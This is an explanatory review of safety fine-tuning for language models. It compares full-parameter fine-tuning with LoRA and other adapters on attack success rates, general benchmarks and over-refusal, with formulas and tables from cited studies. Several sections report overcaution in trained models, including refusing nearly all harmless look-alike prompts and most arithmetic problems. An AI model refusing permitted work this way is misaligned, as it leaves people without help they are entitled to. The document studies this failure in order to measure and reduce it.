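# Full-parameter safety fine-tuning as an upper-bound baseline, and its overfitting and forgetting costs

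## Safety fine-tuning, full updates and low-rank adapters

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes a language model more likely to decline harmful requests. Developers can use full fine-tuning, which may change every number in the model, or they can freeze those numbers and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Researchers who propose an adapter often fully fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same data and treat its results as the best the adapter could achieve.

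A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by a long series of weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers called weights. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it turns a list x of 4,096 numbers into a list y = Wx of the same length, and each entry of y is a weighted sum of all the entries of x. In Llama, Meta's family of open models, every layer has seven large matrices, with four in the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

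*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides model training into pre-training, which gives the model general knowledge from large amounts of unlabeled text, and post-training, which adapts it to specific tasks and requirements. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training. Each step runs the model on a few examples, computes a loss (a number that falls as the output approaches the desired one), calculates how the loss would change with each trainable weight, and moves each of those weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many steps, a weight matrix W has become W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of these changes. Full fine-tuning and LoRA differ in which ΔW they allow.

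### Safety data, refusal training and DPO

Safety data pair harmful requests with safe responses. For example, a user might ask for a text message that looks like it came from his grandmother's bank, so that she will send him her password. The paired response could be: "I can't help with that, because the message would trick her into giving up access to her account. If she wants help with her banking, I can explain how she can authorize someone." Many real entries place the request inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals, for instance through role-play.

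*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical safety training set, SafeEdit-Train, which has 4,050 examples covering nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the safe responses, and the dataset's makers used a classifier to find any that were unsafe and corrected them by hand. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training mixture as refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for benign ones. The helpful answers matter because a model trained only on refusals has no examples of requests it should grant.

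Refusal training is plain imitation. The model reads the request and learns to predict the refusal token by token, by minimizing what *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) gives as the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood. For a request x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, that is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is low when the model gives each successive token of the refusal a high probability, and the loss has no term for the harmful answer.

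Preference training does use the harmful answer. Each example holds a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and it needs no separate reward model to score responses. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β[m(preferred) − m(rejected)]),

where m is the log-probability of a response under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Once the gap between the two responses is wide, the loss is nearly flat and the example exerts little further pull. Mou and colleagues list reinforcement learning with a safety reward as a third common route, though their own experiments cover only refusal training and DPO.

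A safe response can offer help instead of flatly refusing. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used DPO with preferred responses that were both safe and helpful. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5, whose "safe completions" aim to help as much as the safety policy permits. NeST and the experiments by Mou and colleagues still rely on refusals.

### What LoRA restricts

In full fine-tuning ΔW is unrestricted. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training can set each of its 16,777,216 entries independently. The method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced leaves W frozen and writes the update as a product of two thin matrices:

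W' = W + (α/r)BA.

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher picks the rank, r, in advance. At rank 16, each matrix holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the two together hold 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count.

Using fewer parameters limits what the update can do. Matrix A compresses the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and matrix B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter's output therefore depends on at most 16 independent directions in the input and can vary along at most 16 directions, however long training runs. At rank 2,048, the adapter would have as many parameters as the full matrix, but its update would still cover only half of the possible directions. Full fine-tuning can make any update that LoRA can, which is one reason people treat it as an upper bound.

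The constant α scales the update. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that dividing α by r makes the best learning rate (the size of each training step) roughly independent of rank. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect when training begins. After training, the developer can add (α/r)BA to W and discard the adapter, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

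LoRA adapters vary widely in size. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trainable parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, with adapters on every layer's matrices. The first LoRA experiments adapted only two of the attention matrices, while later work tends to adapt all the matrices. Rank and placement both affect how much an adapter can store, so a poor score from one small adapter is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

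### Memory and compute

The main drawback of full fine-tuning is how much memory it needs. Besides the weights, the training program has to store a gradient for each trainable weight, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculate the total for a model with seven billion weights. At four bytes per number, each weight needs four bytes for itself, four for its gradient and eight for the two averages. Sixteen bytes times seven billion is 112 GB, which is more than the 80 GB on a high-end graphics processor (GPU) such as an A100 or H100.

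With LoRA, the frozen weights need no gradients or averages, so they take only two bytes each, or 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. An adapter with 1% as many parameters adds 1.12 GB, for a total of 15.12 GB. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results that also take up memory during training. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a rule of thumb of about 16 GB per billion parameters, which matches the full fine-tuning figure and puts models of more than 100 billion parameters in the terabyte range.

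Low-rank adapters still need the frozen weights in memory, which limits how much memory they can save. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters but only a threefold cut in memory.

LoRA's savings in computation are smaller. For one N by N matrix and one token, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to compute the output, N² to pass gradients back to earlier layers and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr for its thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, it needs about 67% of the work. This reduction may not make training faster in practice. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Biderman and colleagues measured about 15% fewer tokens per second with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, using a public library that they had not optimized. LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% for small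 batches but only about 15% for large ones, where activations take up most of the space.

Full fine-tuning of the seven-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs needs 14 GB on each, which is well within reach of a university group. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB on each, compared with 18.9 GB for LoRA. This may be one reason so many published comparisons with a full fine-tuning baseline use models of seven or eight billion parameters.

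Adapters made it possible to fine-tune models of this size on a single GPU. They are also practical for companies, because an adapter is a small file and one server can hold a single base model in memory and serve many adapters on top of it. A company can train, ship and replace a safety adapter without changing the base model. *You Snooze, You Lose* calls LoRA "a standard for safety alignment".

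Other methods restrict training in different ways. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) estimates which weights most affect safety and trains only the top 1%. NeST groups safety-related neurons in the feed-forward modules into clusters and trains one shared update for each cluster, about 0.4 million parameters on average. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri et al., 2026) leaves all weights unchanged and trains a soft prompt, about 100 learned vectors placed in front of the user's prompt. *ReFT* (2024) edits the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers, with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

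### What the comparisons measure

The first measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that draw a harmful answer. The test prompts should be held out of the training data, since a model could otherwise score well by memorizing which prompts to refuse. Mou and colleagues trained on SafeEdit and tested on three other collections, including WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreaks. A second model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead. These differences make it risky to compare rates across papers, even when the test sets have the same name.

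A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The informative test prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a laptop.

The third measure is performance on general benchmarks, which shows whether safety training has damaged other abilities. Four of them recur in this literature.

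| Benchmark | What it tests | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects, from history to law and computer science; about 14,000 multiple-choice questions | Share of correct options |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics; 500 problems from the larger MATH set | Match between the model's final answer and the reference answer |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic; 1,319 in the test set | Match between the model's final answer and the reference answer |
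| HumanEval | Writing a short Python function from a description; 164 problems | Share of programs that pass all unit tests |

Mou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, before any extra safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 40% of the WildJailbreak prompts and scored 70.4 on MMLU, 71.2 on MATH-500 and 80.9 on HumanEval.

Over-refusal can lower these scores. In the same experiments, an MMLU answer counted as correct only if it began with the right option, so a model that refused or replied in a different format got no credit even if it knew the answer. A large drop on MMLU after safety training can therefore reflect lost knowledge, excessive refusal or a broken answer format, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

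### Training that erodes safety

Related research studies the reverse problem, in which a model that already refuses harmful requests refuses fewer of them after a developer trains it on another task. *SaLoRA* (2025) cites evidence that this can happen with LoRA even when every training example is benign. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, training a random 10% of the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 77.8%, but also raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, from 15.0% to 26.1%.

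Research on fine-tuning for tasks such as arithmetic and research on safety fine-tuning both compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but they define "forgetting" differently. In the first it means losing the ability to refuse, and in the second it means losing ability in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge. In safety fine-tuning, a method that changes the model less may protect these other abilities but result in weaker safety.

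## Why full fine-tuning is treated as an upper bound

Full fine-tuning is treated as an upper bound because it can make any weight update that LoRA can, so it can fit the training data at least as closely as any LoRA adapter. Researchers sometimes conclude that it is also an upper bound on safety, but that does not follow from how well it fits the data.

### The nesting inequality

Let L(W + ΔW) be the training loss after an update ΔW. Then

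min L(W + ΔW) over all ΔW ≤ min L(W + (α/r)BA) over all A and B.

The left side is the lowest training loss that full fine-tuning could reach, and the right side is the lowest that a rank-r adapter could reach. The inequality holds for any loss function, so it applies to both refusal training and DPO. A rank-16 adapter can also make every update that a rank-8 adapter can, so the lowest reachable loss never rises as the rank increases. The same argument covers methods that train only a subset of the weights, because full fine-tuning could leave the other weights unchanged. It does not cover soft prompts, because there may be no change to the weights that has the same effect.

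Suppose ΔW is a 2 by 2 matrix, and the training loss is the sum of squared differences between its entries and those of a target update with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Full fine-tuning can match the target exactly, for a loss of 0. A rank-1 adapter does best by keeping the 3 and dropping the 1, for a loss of 1. If the target had 3 and 0 on its diagonal, it would have rank 1, and both methods would reach a loss of 0. The inequality therefore gives the sign of any gap but not its size, which depends on how many directions the update needs to fit the data.

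Both runs must also start from the same model and use the same data. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned one model on a mixture of safety and general data, and 14.5% of attacks still succeeded on one of their jailbreak tests. With a LoRA adapter trained on the safety data alone, 6.1% succeeded. This is consistent with the inequality because the two runs minimized different losses, but a fully tuned model trained on different data is not an upper bound for the adapter.

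### From training loss to safety

The inequality covers only the training examples, but a developer wants the model to refuse attacks that are not in the training set. In the 2 by 2 case, suppose the 1 in the target came from a quirk of the training examples, and the correct values for new prompts are 3 and 0. Full fine-tuning still has a lower loss than the rank-1 adapter on the training data (0 versus 1), as the inequality requires, but it has a higher loss on new prompts (1 versus 0).

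Full fine-tuning does sometimes score below LoRA in practice. In *FIAT*, Wang, Wieting and Clark (2023) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to answer questions across languages, with about 300 examples in each of 20 Indic languages. When they removed the parts of their method one after another, replacing LoRA with full fine-tuning lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 69.8 to 67.8. On a version of the task with 22,500 examples, the same change lowered it by only 0.6 points. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites results in both directions: adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but LoRA averaged 1.96 points below it across more than 100 tasks on the much smaller T5-base.

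*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the two methods in a larger set of 72 matched pairs of runs on Llama and Qwen models, with the same model, dataset and batch size in each pair. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss on held-out validation data every time, though the margins were small. So the ordering often carries over to new data from the same source. Jailbreaks are a harder case, because attackers write new kinds of prompt that may look nothing like the training set. The attack success rate also differs from loss because it depends on what the model writes and how a judge labels it, rather than on the probability of one reference refusal.

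The inequality does not cover abilities outside the safety data. The loss on a set of refusals has no term for arithmetic, so two sets of weights can fit the refusals equally well and differ greatly on GSM8K. When Mou and colleagues trained on safety data alone, full fine-tuning produced a safer model than LoRA did, but that model lost far more general ability.

The inequality also compares the best points each method could reach, but real training may stop well short of them because it runs for a limited number of steps and depends on the choice of learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) plots final training loss against learning rate for full fine-tuning and several LoRA ranks, and shows that the best rate in one setup can be a poor choice in another. With a bad enough learning rate, full fine-tuning can end with a higher training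 loss than a well-tuned adapter.

### A formal comparison

*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that an adapter can reach only a strict subset of the weight settings available to full fine-tuning. The paper describes an adapter as a function g that turns k trainable numbers, Φ, into a change to all d weights of the model, where k is much smaller than d. The weights become θ₀ + g(Φ), where θ₀ is the frozen starting point. The paper also proves that the settings g can reach have measure zero, in the way that a line has no area within a plane.

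The adapter's subset has measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting of the weights would almost never be one the adapter could reach. This is weak evidence about performance because fine-tuning does not choose settings at random, and the useful ones may lie on or near the subset, as the target with 3 and 0 did.

The paper's other four theorems go beyond nesting and are less secure. One bounds how far an adapter can move the model's outputs, and Liu and colleagues conclude from it that the number of trainable parameters limits how much the model can adapt. But their bound depends on the size of the update at each layer, not on the number of parameters behind it, and even a rank-1 update can be arbitrarily large.

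There is an error in the proof of another theorem, which states that adapters are more sensitive than full fine-tuning to disturbances in the data. The proof relies on H > 0 implying H³ > H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but this fails for small values. For example, if H is the single number 0.5, then H³ is 0.125, and H³ − H/2, which the proof needs to be positive, is −0.125. Adapters may still be more sensitive, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

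The remaining two theorems concern data and rank, and parts of them count against full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues split the error on new data into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest loss the method could reach with unlimited data. Because of nesting, it is no larger for full fine-tuning. The generalization error is the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. For N training examples, they estimate that it scales as √(d/N) for full fine-tuning and √(k/N) for an adapter. A full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 128 times as many parameters as a rank-16 adapter for it, so its estimated generalization error is about 11 times as large. Either method could therefore have the lower total error.

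They also conclude that each extra training example helps full fine-tuning more, because in their formulas full fine-tuning starts with a larger generalization error to remove. Such formulas are too loose to give real error rates. For example, with seven billion weights (d) and 1,000 examples (N), √(d/N) is about 2,600.

The experiments cover 15 datasets and 11 adversarial test sets, whose questions were altered to mislead a model. None of the experiments involve safety training. The LoRA adapters mostly have rank 8. Full fine-tuning did best on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 14.0% to 30.0%, while LoRA reached 22.9%. With the 13-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning scored 47.0% and LoRA 35.9%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to about one percentage point.

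LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests in which the model mostly chooses between two or three labels. With the older model RoBERTa-base, LoRA averaged 90.0 and full fine-tuning 88.7. On adversarial versions of the same tests, full fine-tuning scored higher, with 36.6 against 30.9 for LoRA. The difference also depended on the amount of data. On five classification tasks, LoRA averaged about one point more than full fine-tuning with five examples per class, but slightly less with 200.

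It is hard to predict from these results how LoRA and full fine-tuning would compare in safety training. Safety datasets are often small, and deciding whether to refuse is a bit like choosing between two labels. Both of these conditions would favour LoRA. But jailbreaks are adversarial prompts, and Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had an advantage on such prompts.

### The baseline in a safety experiment

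Qi and colleagues use full fine-tuning as the standard for a method that trains 1% of the weights, Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET). To choose the 1%, they run the model on harmful prompts, and a judge model, Llama Guard 3, estimates the probability that each response is safe. Let S be the average of these probabilities. They score each weight θ by

|σ(θ) × ∂S/∂θ|,

where ∂S/∂θ is how fast S changes with that weight, and σ(θ) is a standard deviation that serves as an estimate of how far the weight will move in training. Since a model picks tokens in discrete steps, which have no slope, they replace each token with a smooth blend of tokens for this calculation. SET then trains the highest-scoring weights on safe responses, using the usual loss.

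The SET experiments used three base models that had not had explicit safety training: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B. Training used 800 examples in batches of eight, for 100 steps, and was run separately with two datasets. CB-Safety pairs harmful requests with plain refusals, and R1-Safety adds the reasoning that leads to each safe response. The tests used 400 HarmBench prompts and a set of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a successful attack. An answer with explicitly prohibited content could get a 4 and count as a failed attack, so the attack success rates understate how often the models produced something harmful.

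Qi and colleagues write that full fine-tuning "theoretically maximizes safety by updating all model parameters". The nesting argument supports only the narrower claim that full fine-tuning could reach a training loss on the 800 examples at least as low as SET's. It doesn't establish that full fine-tuning gives the lowest attack success rate, though it did in this experiment.

On Qwen2.5-7B trained with CB-Safety, the HarmBench attack success rate fell from 72.4% to 6.0% with full fine-tuning and to 7.2% with SET. That is a drop of 66.4 points for full fine-tuning and 65.2 for SET, so SET recovered 65.2/66.4, or 98%, of the gain. In general,

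share of gain recovered = (rate before − rate with the method) / (rate before − rate with full fine-tuning).

The table gives this share for all 12 comparisons. The other figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Safety data | Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | SET | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Safety | HarmBench | 72.4 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1-Safety | WildJailbreak | 77.2 | 25.0 | 26.5 | 97% |
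| Qwen2.5-7B | CB-Safety | HarmBench | 72.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CB-Safety | WildJailbreak | 77.2 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Safety | HarmBench | 55.1 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Safety | WildJailbreak | 67.6 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CB-Safety | HarmBench | 55.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CB-Safety | WildJailbreak | 67.6 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 98% |
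| Llama 3 8B | R1-Safety | HarmBench | 41.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | R1-Safety | WildJailbreak | 62.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | CB-Safety | HarmBench | 41.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | CB-Safety | WildJailbreak | 62.5 | 12.9 | 14.3 | 97% |

For Qwen2.5-14B with R1-Safety, SET's WildJailbreak rate is given here as 14.7, not the 4.7 printed in the paper's comparison with full fine-tuning. The 4.7 is a misprint, since the paper's stated drop of 52.9 points from 67.6 gives 14.7, which is also the figure in its main results table. The misprint would make SET appear to beat full fine-tuning by 8.5 points.

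Full fine-tuning did better in all 12 comparisons, but only by 1.2 to 1.6 points. On 400 prompts, 1.2 points is about five answers, roughly the sampling error of a single rate near 6%, and the table has no error bars. The consistent direction is better evidence of a real difference than any single gap.

The same experiments included a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which recovered only 33% to 61% of the gain. Training a random 1% of the weights recovered 14% to 23%. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about 3% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, three times SET's overall share, so parameter count alone does not explain LoRA's weaker result. The nesting argument cannot be used to rank LoRA and SET, because each can make updates the other cannot. LoRA can change every entry of a matrix, but only with an update of rank 64 or less, while SET can change few entries but has no limit on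 rank. The learning rate and the short training run may also have limited LoRA's result.

### Reading the share of gain

The share of gain makes it easy to compare methods across models with different starting points, and it works for other measures too. In the 72 comparisons in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss while training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. The share can vary a lot by task. By the same formula, LoRA recovered 99% of the gain on writing database queries but only 55% on GSM8K in the scores that Liu and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B.

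A method can recover nearly all of full fine-tuning's safety gain and still allow meaningfully more successful attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, SET recovered 98% of the gain but allowed 20% more successful attacks than full fine-tuning (7.2 versus 6.0). On the 14-billion-parameter model, with the same data and test, it also recovered 98% but allowed 41% more. When both attack success rates are close to zero, their ratio is often more informative than the share of the gain recovered.

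The share of the gain recovered also depends on how unsafe the model was initially. These base models started with HarmBench rates of 41% to 72%, so a gap of 1.2 points barely lowered the share. If a model started at 15% and full fine-tuning brought it to 6.0%, a method that reached 7.2% would have recovered only 87% of the gain. A weak full fine-tuning run also raises every other method's share, because it shrinks the denominator. The share can exceed 100%. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that refused every request would score 109%.

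For this reason, the safety figures should be read alongside capability results. Qi and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, and found that full fine-tuning consistently lowered performance. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a significant drop on GSM8K, which they interpret as forgotten reasoning skills. SET's scores stayed almost the same as the original model's. These tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, while the attack success rates in the table come from base models, so the two sets of results cannot be combined into a single trade-off. The tests also do not cover over-refusal, another way a fully tuned model can be worse than its attack success rate suggests.

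### What the term can properly mean

Full fine-tuning is an upper bound on how well an adapter can fit the safety data, provided that training gets close to the minimum loss. Researchers can partly check this by reporting the final training loss of both models. If the adapter's loss is lower, full fine-tuning did not reach the loss it could have, and its other results are a poor standard for judging the adapter.

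For everything else, including attack success on new prompts, the fully tuned model is only an empirical reference, and an adapter may beat it. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on safety and with the original model on reasoning, and finds that LoRA comes close to both. The original model was not an upper bound either, since LoRA sometimes scored higher on reasoning.

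## Overfitting to safety data and refusing too much

A model overfits when it fits its training examples in a way that makes it behave worse on other inputs. In safety fine-tuning, overfitting includes three problems. A model can memorize the harmful prompts in its training set but still answer new harmful ones. It can learn to refuse certain wording regardless of the request. It can also refuse so readily that it rejects harmless requests. Full fine-tuning can fit the training data more closely than LoRA can, which could make it more prone to all three. In the main experiment comparing the two methods, the fully tuned models were very good at refusing new attacks, and the damage came from excess refusal.

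### Telling the three problems apart

Memorization can be tested by comparing the attack success rate on the training prompts with the rate on new ones. If 1% of attacks succeed on the training prompts and 2% succeed on new jailbreaks, the model has learned something general, but if 40% of the new ones succeed, it has mostly memorized the training prompts. The new prompts should include new kinds of attack, since a model may learn to spot one role-play template and miss another. SafeEdit contains 48 kinds of jailbreak, with only 15 in its training set, which leaves 33 for such a test.

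Researchers can test whether a model's refusals depend on wording by changing the words and the harm separately. They can restate a harmful request in new words and check whether the model still refuses, or they can keep most of the words, remove the harm and check whether the model now answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach, using GPT-4o to turn harmful training prompts into harmless ones that kept as much of the original text as possible. For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about opening one legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The last rewrite of the filing cabinet question was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

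The table shows refusal rates on these harmless prompts for a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals largely removed, before and after refusal training. In the last column, the loss weighted harmless examples at 0.8 and refusals at 0.2.

| Harmless prompt | Before training (%) | Safety data only (%) | With harmless examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the training prompt | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
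| Rewrite 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Rewrite 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Rewrite 3, most distant | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

In the last column, the refusal rate falls as the wording moves away from the training prompts, as we would expect if the model had learned to refuse based on wording. When the model is trained on safety data alone, the rate hardly falls, so refusal has spread well beyond the wording of the training set.

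Refusal also spread to prompts unrelated to the safety data. After training on safety data mixed with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the same model refused 95.75% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, up from 0% before. A similarly trained Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.4%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is crude, but miscounting is unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 96%. These rates are unusually high for models trained on mixed data.

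### Why refusals spread

Refusals spread from one prompt to another because the prompts share weights. Let f(x) be the log-probability that the model refuses prompt x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its slopes with respect to every trainable weight. A small training step towards refusing a harmful prompt x changes the weights by η∇f(x), where η is the learning rate. For any other prompt x′, the log-probability of refusal then changes by about

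Δf(x′) ≈ η ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

The dot product is large and positive when the same changes to the weights make the model more likely to refuse both prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a similar quantity for the first token of the response, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that sound harmful started high and stayed about the same throughout training. Refusal training had therefore not taught the model to separate the two groups, and each step that raised refusals of one also raised refusals of the other.

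The approximation applies to both full fine-tuning and LoRA, except that with LoRA the slopes are those of the adapter's parameters. How much either method over-refuses depends on how similar the two lists of slopes are. Training only an adapter could raise or lower that similarity, so the approximation doesn't imply that either method will over-refuse more. Lu and colleagues used LoRA, so their measurements show that the problem can arise without training every weight.

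### Benchmarks for over-refusal

XSTest, the most common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 hand-written safe prompts. Many contain a word with both a violent and a harmless meaning, as in "Where can I shoot a photo?" It also has 200 unsafe prompts to identify models that do well on the safe ones only because they answer everything.

OR-Bench serves the same purpose, and researchers often use its hard subset. According to *FalseReject* (2025), the subset's creators chose its prompts by how often language models rejected them. Refusal rates on it are therefore higher than a typical user would see. The Llama model that Xue and colleagues used refused 16.8% of the hard prompts before safety training and 99.85% afterwards. CoCoNot, a third benchmark, has 379 harmless prompts. Its makers used GPT-4 to expand them from handwritten examples.

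Most XSTest prompts are short questions. WildJailbreak includes long role-play and hypothetical scenarios that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. A model trained on jailbreaks may answer XSTest's harmless questions and still refuse these scenarios, so it should be tested on both datasets.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same jailbreaks

Mou and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from SafeEdit. They started from three models that could already follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The table gives the results of training on safety data alone. WildJailbreak figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. The other benchmarks are described earlier.

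| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Refusal training, full | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| DPO, full | 15.95 | 7.64 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 7.71 | 70.20 | 71.6 | 81.52 |
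| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Refusal training, full | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| Refusal training, LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| DPO, full | 6.45 | 7.37 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| DPO, LoRA | 11.15 | 7.58 | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.79 |
| **Mistral-7B**, before | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Refusal training, full | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
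| Refusal training, LoRA | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |
| DPO, full | 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.70 |
| DPO, LoRA | 40.00 | 6.53 | 55.12 | 11.8 | 38.49 |

Full fine-tuning gave a lower attack success rate than LoRA in all six comparisons. Of WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful test prompts, one (0.05%) succeeded against Qwen after full refusal training, one against Llama and none against Mistral. With LoRA, the counts were 156, 9 and 143. LoRA recovered 81% of full fine-tuning's safety gain on Qwen, 98% on Llama and 87% on Mistral.

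The gap was wider with DPO, where LoRA recovered only 60% of the safety gain on Llama, 44% on Qwen and 29% on Mistral. The Mistral comparison is a poor measure of what LoRA gave up, because full DPO left that model with scores of 0.16 on MMLU and 2.04 on MT-Bench. On Qwen, full DPO lowered MATH-500 by 4.8 points and MMLU by less than half a point, so LoRA's weaker safety is a more serious drawback there.

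These results are strong evidence that the fully tuned models had not simply memorized their training prompts. Mou and colleagues did not report attack success on the training set, but the rate on new attacks was so close to zero that memorization could not have done much harm. After full refusal training, attack success on two other jailbreak tests, SG-Bench and SALAD-Bench, was also 0.1% or lower for every model. The Qwen model cannot have achieved its result by refusing everything, which would do as well on all of these tests, because it still scored 67.22 on MMLU and 79.69 on HumanEval.

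The overfitting in this experiment was excess refusal. Mou and colleagues read through responses from the Llama and Mistral models whose MMLU scores had collapsed and found that these models often refused harmless instructions. They did not measure how often, and they did not run XSTest or OR-Bench. With little extra work, they could also have measured the refusal rate on the 210 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, which are written in the style of jailbreaks.

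### A score below chance

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed on every question would score about 25%. Llama's 9.34 after full refusal training is too low to be the result of lost knowledge alone. The score could fall below 25% because an answer counted only if it began with the correct option. If Llama was right at least a quarter of the time when it named an option, it did so on at most 37% of the questions (9.34 divided by 0.25). If it was as accurate on those questions as the original model was overall, it named an option on about 17%. On most questions, it refused or answered in some other form.

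The DPO result for Llama suggests that answer format was a large part of the problem. Full DPO cut the MMLU score to 11.83 but left MATH-500 unchanged at 45.8 and MT-Bench nearly unchanged at 7.37. A model that refused most requests or had lost most of its knowledge could not have kept those scores. In an example from Mou and colleagues, this model gets a multiple-choice question wrong and also ignores the instruction on how to format its answer.

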